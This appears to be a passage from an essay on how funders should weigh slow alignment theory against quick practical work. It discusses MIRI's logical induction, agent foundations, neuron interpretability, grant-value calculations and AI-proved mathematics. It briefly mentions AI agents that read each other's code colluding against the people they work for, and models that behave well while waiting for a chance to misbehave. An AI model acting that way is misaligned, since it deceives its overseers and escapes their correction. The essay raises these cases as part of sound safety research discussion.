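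Supporters also expect methods that work on today's AI systems to fail on stronger ones. Reading models' written reasoning, the easiest way to monitor them, is already starting to fail because newer models can do more without writing it out. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to foresee such a failure. But if theorists study idealised agents and powerful AI turns out to be something else, their theorems may carry over no better than the engineers' methods.

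The remaining claim is that nobody can foresee the uses of deep theory. Nobody foresaw the uses of Hamilton's mechanics or the failure of the vortex atom. This uncertainty is a good reason not to reject a theory just because it has no use, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two theories that have none.

### Deconfusion

MIRI calls removing confusion "deconfusion", which Soares explains as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 got into trouble, as children still do, when they asked what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. After Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century, an ordinary student could discuss infinity coherently. Soares thinks conversations about AI risk have improved in the same way. In 1998, he says, serious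 people went in circles about whether intelligence was a coherent idea, or whether someone could just unplug a dangerous machine. Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip those debates by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

His other examples include Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations, and Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before anyone could teach it as a method.

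These examples support the argument less than they seem to. By 1831, Faraday had made a current-carrying wire rotate around a magnet and generated a current by moving a magnet, decades before Maxwell's equations. Archimedes calculated the area of a segment of a parabola and proved his answer. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. All three had results that others could check while the concepts were still rough, so they are examples of early research affordances, not of understanding that had yet to produce results.

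MIRI had less to show in 2018. The year before, it had started new research that included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by many small corrections. It wanted a method that was equally general but easier to understand and align. Soares wrote that people had to judge the progress mostly from abstract arguments, "supported only weakly" by demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

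MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default. Soares thought a successful theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number. This guards against rounding errors but doesn't speed anything up, so a theory like that would be safe to publish. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning, and publishing it could bring dangerous AI closer. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. These are reasonable concerns, but the policy deprived MIRI of outside criticism when it had few demonstrations to rely on. Soares listed lost feedback and harder fundraising among the drawbacks.

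The remaining signs were ones MIRI's staff could see for themselves. The work kept raising new questions and revealing connections between strands that had looked unrelated. While working on something else, Soares solved the original version of an older problem about how an agent can trust the successors it builds. Ordinary good engineers could now contribute, whereas MIRI had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician. None of the staff expected the research to die out soon.

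Two years later, MIRI gave up on it as its main effort. MIRI reported in its update at the end of 2020 that the directions started in 2017 had largely failed, because neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky still had enough hope in them. The signs had been reported sincerely, but they were poor predictors even over two years, and a vortex theorist in 1877 could have pointed to most of them too.

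### What logical induction is

Logical induction is the best test of deconfusion because anyone can read it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a flaw in ordinary probability theory, which requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, since every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody can meet that standard without calculating the digit, and the theory has no rule for what to believe before then.

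Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day $n$ the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for every statement $\varphi$. A share in $\varphi$ pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process proves one theorem after another.

Let $V_n(W)$ be what a trader's accumulated shares and cash are worth on day $n$ in a world $W$, where a "world" is any assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if

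$$\inf_{n,W} V_n(W) > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{n,W} V_n(W) = \infty,$$

which means that the possible losses have a limit and the possible gains don't. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no reasonably fast trader can exploit. ("Reasonably fast" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.)

This makes the prices sensible. Suppose the market covers an endless list of programs, none of which can output both 0 and 1, and charges 60 cents for "this program outputs 0" and 60 cents for "this program outputs 1". For each program, a trader can sell one share of each claim for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents. Over the whole list, that profit has no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such pairs at a total of about a dollar or less, even for programs that nobody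 has run yet.

Digits of π work similarly. If "the $n$th digit is a 7" always cost 50 cents, someone who kept selling it would gain 50 cents nine times out of ten and lose 50 cents the other time, an average profit of 40 cents. The price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. It simulates a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget and adds their orders together. Each order must vary smoothly with prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices leaves the combined traders with almost nothing to gain in any world. The algorithm halves the gain it allows each day, so the total never exceeds a dollar.

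Garrabrant and colleagues prove from the one criterion about traders that the probabilities converge, that they become logically consistent in the limit, and that a logical inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But nearly all these guarantees concern the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop a market from being a logical inductor, so it could price 1 + 1 = 2 at one cent for the first million days and still qualify. The algorithm also wastes computing time and doesn't decide what is worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

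### What people have done with it

Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and now somebody could.

Other theorists have since worked on related problems. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a theory of decisions for agents that can't work out everything their beliefs imply, for example when they play games against opponents who can predict them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its literature. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead studies estimators that would work from arguments about why a quantity should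 have a certain value, whereas a logical inductor relies on whichever prediction methods have done well so far.

A reflective oracle, also on MIRI's list of achievements, is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) returns to the idea, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar device in a theory of how several learning agents interact.

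Researchers have derived a good deal about mathematical reasoning from logical induction. But ten years after its publication, there is no well-known case of anyone using it to predict, explain or repair an actual AI system, so Dewey's complaint still applies.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It made policy and public communication its priorities, hoping to persuade governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Its agent-foundations team left later that year. MIRI was also pessimistic about practical alignment research, so this change did not mean it had adopted the affordance-first rule.

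Work on agent foundations continued elsewhere. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) surveys it for colleagues who might join in. Some of the best results are older ones that researchers have since strengthened. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Mathematicians working with MIRI proved that two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will.

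The proof uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then it can prove $\varphi$. Let $\varphi$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of $\varphi$ exists, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes $\varphi$ true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $\varphi$.

Researchers have checked arguments of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean. Andrew Critch found a version of the theorem for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, but nobody knows how long the proofs have to be for real programs. Levine hopes for a formula that would give the required length. He also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for.

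In a result closer to actual AI systems, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that enough tests of how an agent's choices change with conditions reveal its whole picture of what causes what, so far as it affects the agent's score. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments, one that works only on patients with some hidden trait and one that works only on patients without it. Experimenters vary the share of patients who have the trait, tell the agent the share, and watch when it changes its choice. If it switches at one quarter, it must believe that the first treatment is three times as likely to work on patients with the trait as the second is on patients without it, because $\tfrac14 \times 3 = \tfrac34 \times 1$.

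Their theorem assumes that the experimenters already know what the agent wants and can question it as often as they like. Nobody can work out an agent's beliefs and goals together from behaviour alone, since many combinations would lead to the same actions. Levine lists a version of the theorem for a limited number of noisy experiments as an open problem. This gives outsiders a definite next step towards real systems, which MIRI could not offer them in 2018.

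### Theory without experiments

Altair thinks it would be a mistake to expect experiments from this field. In *Agent foundations* he argues that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, that building one to find out would be far too dangerous, and that today's models don't show the behaviour in question. He also thinks researchers already have the facts they need, because they know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out. A chemist, by contrast, needs experiments because too many different laws of matter are possible. Altair thinks researchers in his field are confused about what follows from the facts they have, and that looking at more examples wouldn't resolve this.

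He mentions cosmologists, who can't experiment on the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions mostly right at the first attempt. Neither group relied on thought alone. Cosmologists observe the universe with telescopes, and Enrico Fermi's team built about thirty smaller piles and measured how neutrons behaved in them before starting the first reactor in December 1942.

A commenter on the essay objects that the theory of computation was picked as an example because it succeeded, while most pure mathematics never finds a use and people forget it. Computation may also have been unusually easy to define cleanly. The commenter adds that humans and current AI models are both somewhat like agents, so a theory of agents should yield testable claims about them. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it when applied to the first dangerous systems.

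Another commenter replies that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes that experiments are a bad idea. Thinking from first principles produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and those successes may be worth all the failures. The critic answers that scientists used experiments to separate the good physical theories from the bad ones.

The reply is right that a low success rate doesn't rule out a method. But unlike many forgotten experiments, which eliminated a possibility, a forgotten theorem about imaginary agents usually hasn't eliminated anything about real ones. Altair has the better case when the question is purely mathematical, as Turing's was. Much of agent foundations, though, depends on how closely AI systems resemble agents with stable goals, which is not a purely mathematical question.

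### Whether breakthroughs can have a plan

In response to the DeepMind team's pragmatic turn, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to asking researchers how their work will be useful. He argues, in what he calls a provocative version of his view, that it is nearly impossible to explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He thinks that people who keep asking what will have the most impact within ten years stop following their curiosity, and that open-ended curiosity often drives important science. He also thinks much of the field no longer even tries to solve the problem.

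The six successes, from Copernicus to Bell, fit his claim only partly. Hamilton and Bell could not have foreseen the later uses of their work. But Carnot wanted to know how far engines could improve, and Shannon worked on communication at a telephone company, so both could have explained fairly well what their theories were for.

One reply to Ngo is that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Some researchers expect such improvements to reduce the risk from AI a great deal, so it is unfair to say they have given up. Another is that curiosity helped create the danger, since curious people drove most AI research until recently. Ngo answers that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and to scores that are easier to measure. He admits that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight.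 Even if his is right, the objection stands, because a theory that explained intelligence well could help people build it. MIRI stopped publishing for this reason.

### Frames that lead to better frames

John Wentworth, a theorist who works on how minds divide the world into concepts, has a more modest standard, by which a frame may be worth working on because it is likely to lead to a better one. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which Wentworth said that his own programme, natural abstraction, was not a good paradigm for alignment but would probably produce something closer to one. The right paradigm might be about three steps away. The essay also reports, from memory and with less confidence, that Wentworth objected to AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned. He apparently thought it was workable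 for now but unlikely to lead to anything better.

Some frames did prove useful in this way. Sommerfeld's rules for electrons failed for most atoms, but Heisenberg took his quantum condition from them. A funder would still find the standard hard to apply, because almost any disappointing programme might lead to a better one. Three steps also have to succeed, and if each has an even chance, all three succeed one time in eight.

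A commenter on the essay suggests it is more useful to ask whether the work depends on its assumptions being right or would help researchers discover where they are wrong. Wentworth and David Lorell's later work on "natural latents" does fairly well by this standard. They give conditions under which two minds that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. Researchers could look for AI systems whose concepts don't translate and ask which condition fails.

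### The defence of full interpretability

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal that DeepMind's team gave up, a full understanding of how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he compares partial methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message shows only a little, so the programmer can easily misunderstand the problem. A debugger shows several wrong assumptions at once. Fuller understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model behaves well either because it is honest or because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply when AI systems look very different.

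Unlike Altair, Gao has experiments and ways of scoring them. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, that circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits, but he thinks the method could extend to existing models. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so those tests leave plenty of room to measure progress.

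A funder doesn't need to believe that full understanding is possible to pay for work that keeps improving on strict tests. One sceptical reader asks what "full understanding" could mean, since an AI system contains more detail about the world than any human can hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes it. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete explanations, the reader sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. This objection to the goal seems right, and Gao himself says the goal might be impossible. But the same reader likes most of the research and expects it to last longer than the alternatives.

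### Single neurons, reconsidered

The recent argument about neurons is a test of whether rethinking a basic frame is still worthwhile. A neuron in a language model outputs a single number, positive or negative. For years most interpretability researchers believed in superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The evidence looked strong. In 2023, a rater scored neurons in one small model from 0 to 14, and the typical neuron got a 0 because the rater found no explanation for it.

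Taking positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata helped discover the best-known example of superposition, a car detector that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, but now calls it a misreading and reports never having seen another such circuit.

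In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a different model. When they switched off the weakest 92% of activations in the neurons they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

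Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Its effect on the output is always the same, but it seems to mix unrelated concepts if you study only what makes it fire.

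Interpretability already has some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text with neurons chosen by their meaning. These beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods. Examining neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours, and suggested that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge hide it instead.

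This is good evidence that questioning a basic frame can quickly produce useful results. It is weaker support for funding theory before it enables anything, because these researchers examined real networks and had results that others could check from the start. Superposition was also a basic reframing, and if Cammarata is right, it misled much of the field. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* warns that people who agree on a wrong frame can waste more than people who know they disagree.

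Cammarata's essay also had forerunners. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had reported that neurons can describe a model's computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders can. Researchers might well have changed their minds without the essay, perhaps some months later.

The matter is not settled. The pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. Within the same family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The biggest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each word or piece of a word, twenty times as many as the smallest. A person can't read that many, even if each one is easy to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*,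 agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition in the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Cammarata's 90% comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and inneratom-ai has announced a study to test it.

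## Dividing money between the two criteria when time is short

A funder who finds both rules partly convincing still has to divide a budget between quick projects and slow ones. A rough calculation shows which disagreements matter to that choice, but it can't determine the right split.

### What a grant is worth before a deadline

The expected value of a theory grant is

$$\text{value} = p \times V \times F(T).$$

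Here $p$ is the chance that the theory ever succeeds, and $V$ is the value of success. $F(T)$ is the chance that a successful theory produces that value within $T$ years, the time left before people need it.

Compare two invented grants of $5 million each. The quick one pays for a better lie detector for language models. It has a 50% chance of producing something worth $100 million, and success takes two and a half years on average. The slow one pays for a theory of what it means for an AI system to have a goal. It has a 2% chance of producing something worth $10 billion, but two things have to happen in turn. Theorists have to find the right concepts, and then somebody has to connect them with real AI systems. Suppose each step takes 20 years on average, which makes a total delay of 40 years. (Ekert used Bell's theorem after 27 years and Diesel used Carnot's limit after 73.)

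If each wait is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted, the chances of success by year $T$ are

$$F_{\text{quick}} = 1 - e^{-T/2.5}, \qquad F_{\text{slow}} = 1 - e^{-T/20}\left(1 + \frac{T}{20}\right).$$

| Deadline | Quick: chance of being in time | Quick: value ($ million) | Slow: chance of being in time | Slow: value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 43 | 2.6% | 5 |
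| 20 years | nearly 100% | 50 | 26% | 53 |
| 50 years | 100% | 50 | 71% | 143 |

With five years left, the quick grant is worth eight times as much as the slow one, which barely covers its cost. With 20 years left, the two are worth about the same, and with 50, the slow one is worth nearly three times as much as the quick one.

### Which assumption decides the result

The deadline matters most here. Extending it from five years to 50 multiplies the slow grant's value by 27 but raises the quick grant's value by only 16%.

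The assumed value of success is more troublesome because there is so little evidence about it. Someone who thinks the slow theory would be worth $100 billion instead of $10 billion can justify funding it even with a five-year deadline, and nobody can show that the higher figure is wrong. But if the figure is higher because the theory might prevent a catastrophe, the lie detector should be valued more highly too, since it might help prevent the same catastrophe.

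Most funders don't know the deadline, so they have to average over several possible ones. A funder who thinks 5, 20 and 50 years are equally likely should value the slow grant at $67 million and the quick one at $48 million. The slow grant is worth more on average because it does so well when there is plenty of time. If the two longer deadlines are as likely as each other, the quick grant is worth more only when the five-year deadline has a probability above about 56%.

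The case for starting the slow project now is weaker when the deadline is far away. A funder who waits five years loses only 8% of the project's value if the deadline is 50 years away, but about a third if it is 20 years away.

### Being able to stop

So far we have assumed that each grant costs $5 million whatever happens. Suppose instead that the funder pays $1 million at first, and the other $4 million only if the researchers first settle a question that older accounts left open. The cautious estimate, based on the ten historical frames, is that this happened in 75% of successes and 17% of failures.

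About 18% of slow projects would then get the second payment. The average cost falls to $1.7 million, while the funder keeps three quarters of the successes, so each dollar produces a little over twice as many successes. Quick projects gain only about a third, because half of them were going to succeed anyway. With a 20-year deadline, slow projects return $23 for each dollar and quick ones $13. With a five-year deadline, slow projects return only $2 even with staging, compared with $11 for quick ones.

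The historical reframings had about ten years to show the sign, but a real funder would want to check sooner. Turing's, Shannon's and Bell's would have shown it on the day they were published, but Carnot's readers might have needed longer to see it.

### Whether AI shortens the delay

AI could change these sums by speeding up the theory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

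OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. Even at $1,000, and if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, each result would have cost about $11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

Progress was also fast. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an earlier model found ten major results in August for about $2,000 in total. By 21 September, a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

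The number of machine-checked proofs has grown along with the number of results. All ten of the August results had proofs in Lean, as did 42% of the much larger October set. Funders can rely on a checked proof without finding a specialist to read it. Unchecked arguments are riskier. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. But checking can be laborious. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result.

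Faster proofs don't shorten the whole delay by the same amount. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes one person about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. AI is still bad at some parts of the job, and people need time to understand the results.

With a five-year deadline, the value of the slow grant depends heavily on how much AI speeds up each step. If AI makes the theorists' step ten times as fast, but connecting the theory with real systems takes as long as before, the grant's value rises from $5 million to $29 million, which is still less than the quick grant's $43 million. If AI makes both steps ten times as fast, the value rises to $143 million, the same as with a 50-year deadline without AI's help. If AI makes both steps only 50% faster, the value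 rises to $11 million.

AI may also bring the deadline closer. The chance that theory arrives in time depends only on how its delay compares with the time left until dangerous AI arrives. If AI halves both, the chance stays the same. It improves only if AI speeds up theory more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI.

### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

The October results answer questions that people had already stated. One settles whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. For decades mathematicians had tried to settle this by using a particular type of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, and the model found a way round that obstacle. This was not routine work, but the question made sense only because Turing and Church had defined what an algorithm is in 1936.

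Alignment theorists often lack such definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, had to settle on a criterion for sensible probabilities before they could prove anything about logical induction. The rest was hard mathematics of a familiar kind. A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement captures what people wanted to know. For a word like "goal", that may take most of the effort.

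Twenty-five Fields medalists made a similar point about mathematics as a whole in a September 2026 declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If a company can get the answer without that process, a solved problem is weaker evidence that anyone understands more.

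Gowers disagrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), replying that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, and that there is nothing wrong with that. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have changed before, for example when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs.

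Gowers's own work is a difficult case for the understanding-first rule. His group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without those insights, and he writes that one of the main motivations for the work has gone. He is still interested in how people prove theorems, but a funder who had paid for the research only to get a theorem prover would have seen another approach succeed first.

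The medallists' distinction matters for alignment however mathematicians settle their dispute. A theorem about the wrong definition of "goal" could make a dangerous system look safe. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what to ask. This is too strong as a general rule, since engine builders managed without Carnot's theory, but it seems right about questions as unclear as those in alignment.

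AI already does some of the work in neighbouring research, such as writing the descriptions of neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested. A model that proves theorems could also help theorists choose definitions by showing which ones fail. Someone who proposes a definition of "goal" could ask the model for an absurd system that satisfies it, and drop the definition the same day if it finds one. Some of the open problems in Levine's survey, such as how long the proofs have to be before two real programs will cooperate, may be precise enough to give to a model now. A funder should therefore expect to pay much less for answers to stated problems, and should save more of the money for people who can state new ones.

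### What two funders ask for now

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and AI companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million available, which included £5.6 million from OpenAI, averages about £450,000 per funded project.

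The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria that reviewers apply. A proposal must be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team must be likely to deliver. Feasibility includes having clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes. An actionable proposal has "clear, tangible outputs" and a plan for getting the findings to people who can use them. Applicants should also consider what industry or regulators need.

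Theorists can meet these criteria if they expect to prove something. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the Institute welcomes proposals outside the list. It quotes two of the project's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, as particularly favouring work towards provable guarantees. One of the three projects it chose to describe applies the economics of rules, incentives and information to controlling AI.

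The limits are clearest in the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*, a list of questions about how AI systems learn. It includes impossibility results, so a theorist like Turing would be eligible. But the guarantees it lists are for agents "that can actually run on frontier-scale hardware", not idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power, so logical induction would be a poor fit. Someone who wanted two years to become less confused about goals, with no theorem in view, would struggle to show that the work was either "feasible" or "actionable".

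The UK AI Security Institute first expected to open a second round in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expects to run other academic grants. For a theorist whose work takes ten years, the lack of a regular second round may be a bigger obstacle than any of the criteria.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, leaves more room for conceptual work. Its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, includes questions about what it means for an AI system to be misaligned and when "goal" is the right concept for predicting what a system will do. MIRI's theorists mostly assumed that powerful AI would have goals. The agenda excludes product engineering aimed at immediate applications, so Schmidt Sciences isn't applying a strict affordance-first rule.

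But Schmidt Sciences does want answers that bear on real systems. It asks for a definition of misalignment that helps people make decisions, and it asks which theoretical predictions about learning hold in practice. Most work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors has been theoretical, and it now wants to encourage experiments. It doesn't accept projects exclusively about interpretability, for which it has a separate programme.

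Both funders will pay for theory with no practical use if it yields a proof or a prediction. Neither offers much to someone who has only a promising way of thinking. Schmidt Sciences is also one of the Alignment Project's backers, so a theorist rejected by one can't count on the other to judge very differently.

### A fixed share for understanding

A funder could reserve part of the budget for theory with no known use and have different reviewers judge those proposals. This would keep quick projects from winning every comparison just because their results are easier to describe.

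Splitting the money makes sense only if each kind of grant has diminishing returns. Otherwise the funder should put everything into whichever kind is better. Suppose the value from each kind grows with the square root of the money spent on it, because the best proposals get funded first. If $A$ is the value of the slow grant and $B$ the value of the quick one, the funder should choose the slow share $s$ that maximises $A\sqrt{s} + B\sqrt{1-s}$, which gives

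$$s = \frac{A^2}{A^2 + B^2}.$$

With the invented grants, the best share for slow work is 1.5% for a five-year deadline, 53% for a 20-year deadline and 89% for a 50-year deadline. A funder who sees an 80% chance that the deadline is five years, and a 10% chance each that it is 20 or 50 years, should still give slow work about 22%.

The strongest objection is that a guaranteed share protects bad work as well as good. Reviewers have to spend it even in a year when every proposal is poor, and researchers who never compete with outsiders can go years satisfying only one another, as many memeticists did. The best share also changes so much with the deadline that a figure chosen in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028. A funder could reduce both problems by reviewing the share every year and letting reviewers carry money over.

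### Staged grants judged by research affordances

Under this rule, a theorist gets a small grant first, and more if outsiders can check a new result about the kind of system the theory describes. The calculation above suggests that this roughly doubles what a funder gets for each dollar spent on slow work. Being wrong about a project also costs little, so a funder can try more projects.

The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears and requires grantees to report on milestones. That suits a researcher who knows what the next step is. But someone who finds after six months that the original question was confused may have made the project's most important progress and still have missed a milestone. For theory, it would be better to agree on what kind of result would justify more money, and check for it once after a year or two.

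The best objection to staged grants is now that AI may make the first stage too easy to pass. A new theorem was a useful sign partly because it was hard to get. If any theorist can have a model prove something for a few hundred dollars, many more unproductive projects will pass. If half of the failures pass the first stage instead of 17%, the gain from staging drops from a little over 100% to about 24%. The funder would then have to ask for something harder to produce on demand, such as correctly predicting something about an existing AI system that rival theories did not predict.

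### Prizes for results

A funder who offers a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will achieve it. An unknown researcher or an AI company can win. Prizes suit problems like Levine's, where experts can agree beforehand on what would count as a solution. Once they had agreed on the formal statement, a Lean proof would make judging easy.

Gans (2026) recalls in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that the Navier–Stokes problem carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI's model solved it, but $1 million can hardly have been much of an incentive for a company of that size. A funder who wants a stated theorem proved may now do better to buy computing time and try the problem before offering a prize.

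A more serious difficulty is that someone has to state a problem before anyone can offer a prize for solving it. Turing could have won a prize for the decision problem, because Hilbert and Ackermann had posed it precisely. Nobody could have offered one for Bell's theorem in 1963, since hardly anyone thought there was a question to answer. Prizes therefore do least for the kind of work that the understanding-first rule is meant to protect.

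A funder could instead reward important ideas afterwards, without naming the problem in advance. But researchers need an income while they work, and a judge might need decades to recognise the importance of what they had done. Carnot, for example, died before Clapeyron revived his theory.
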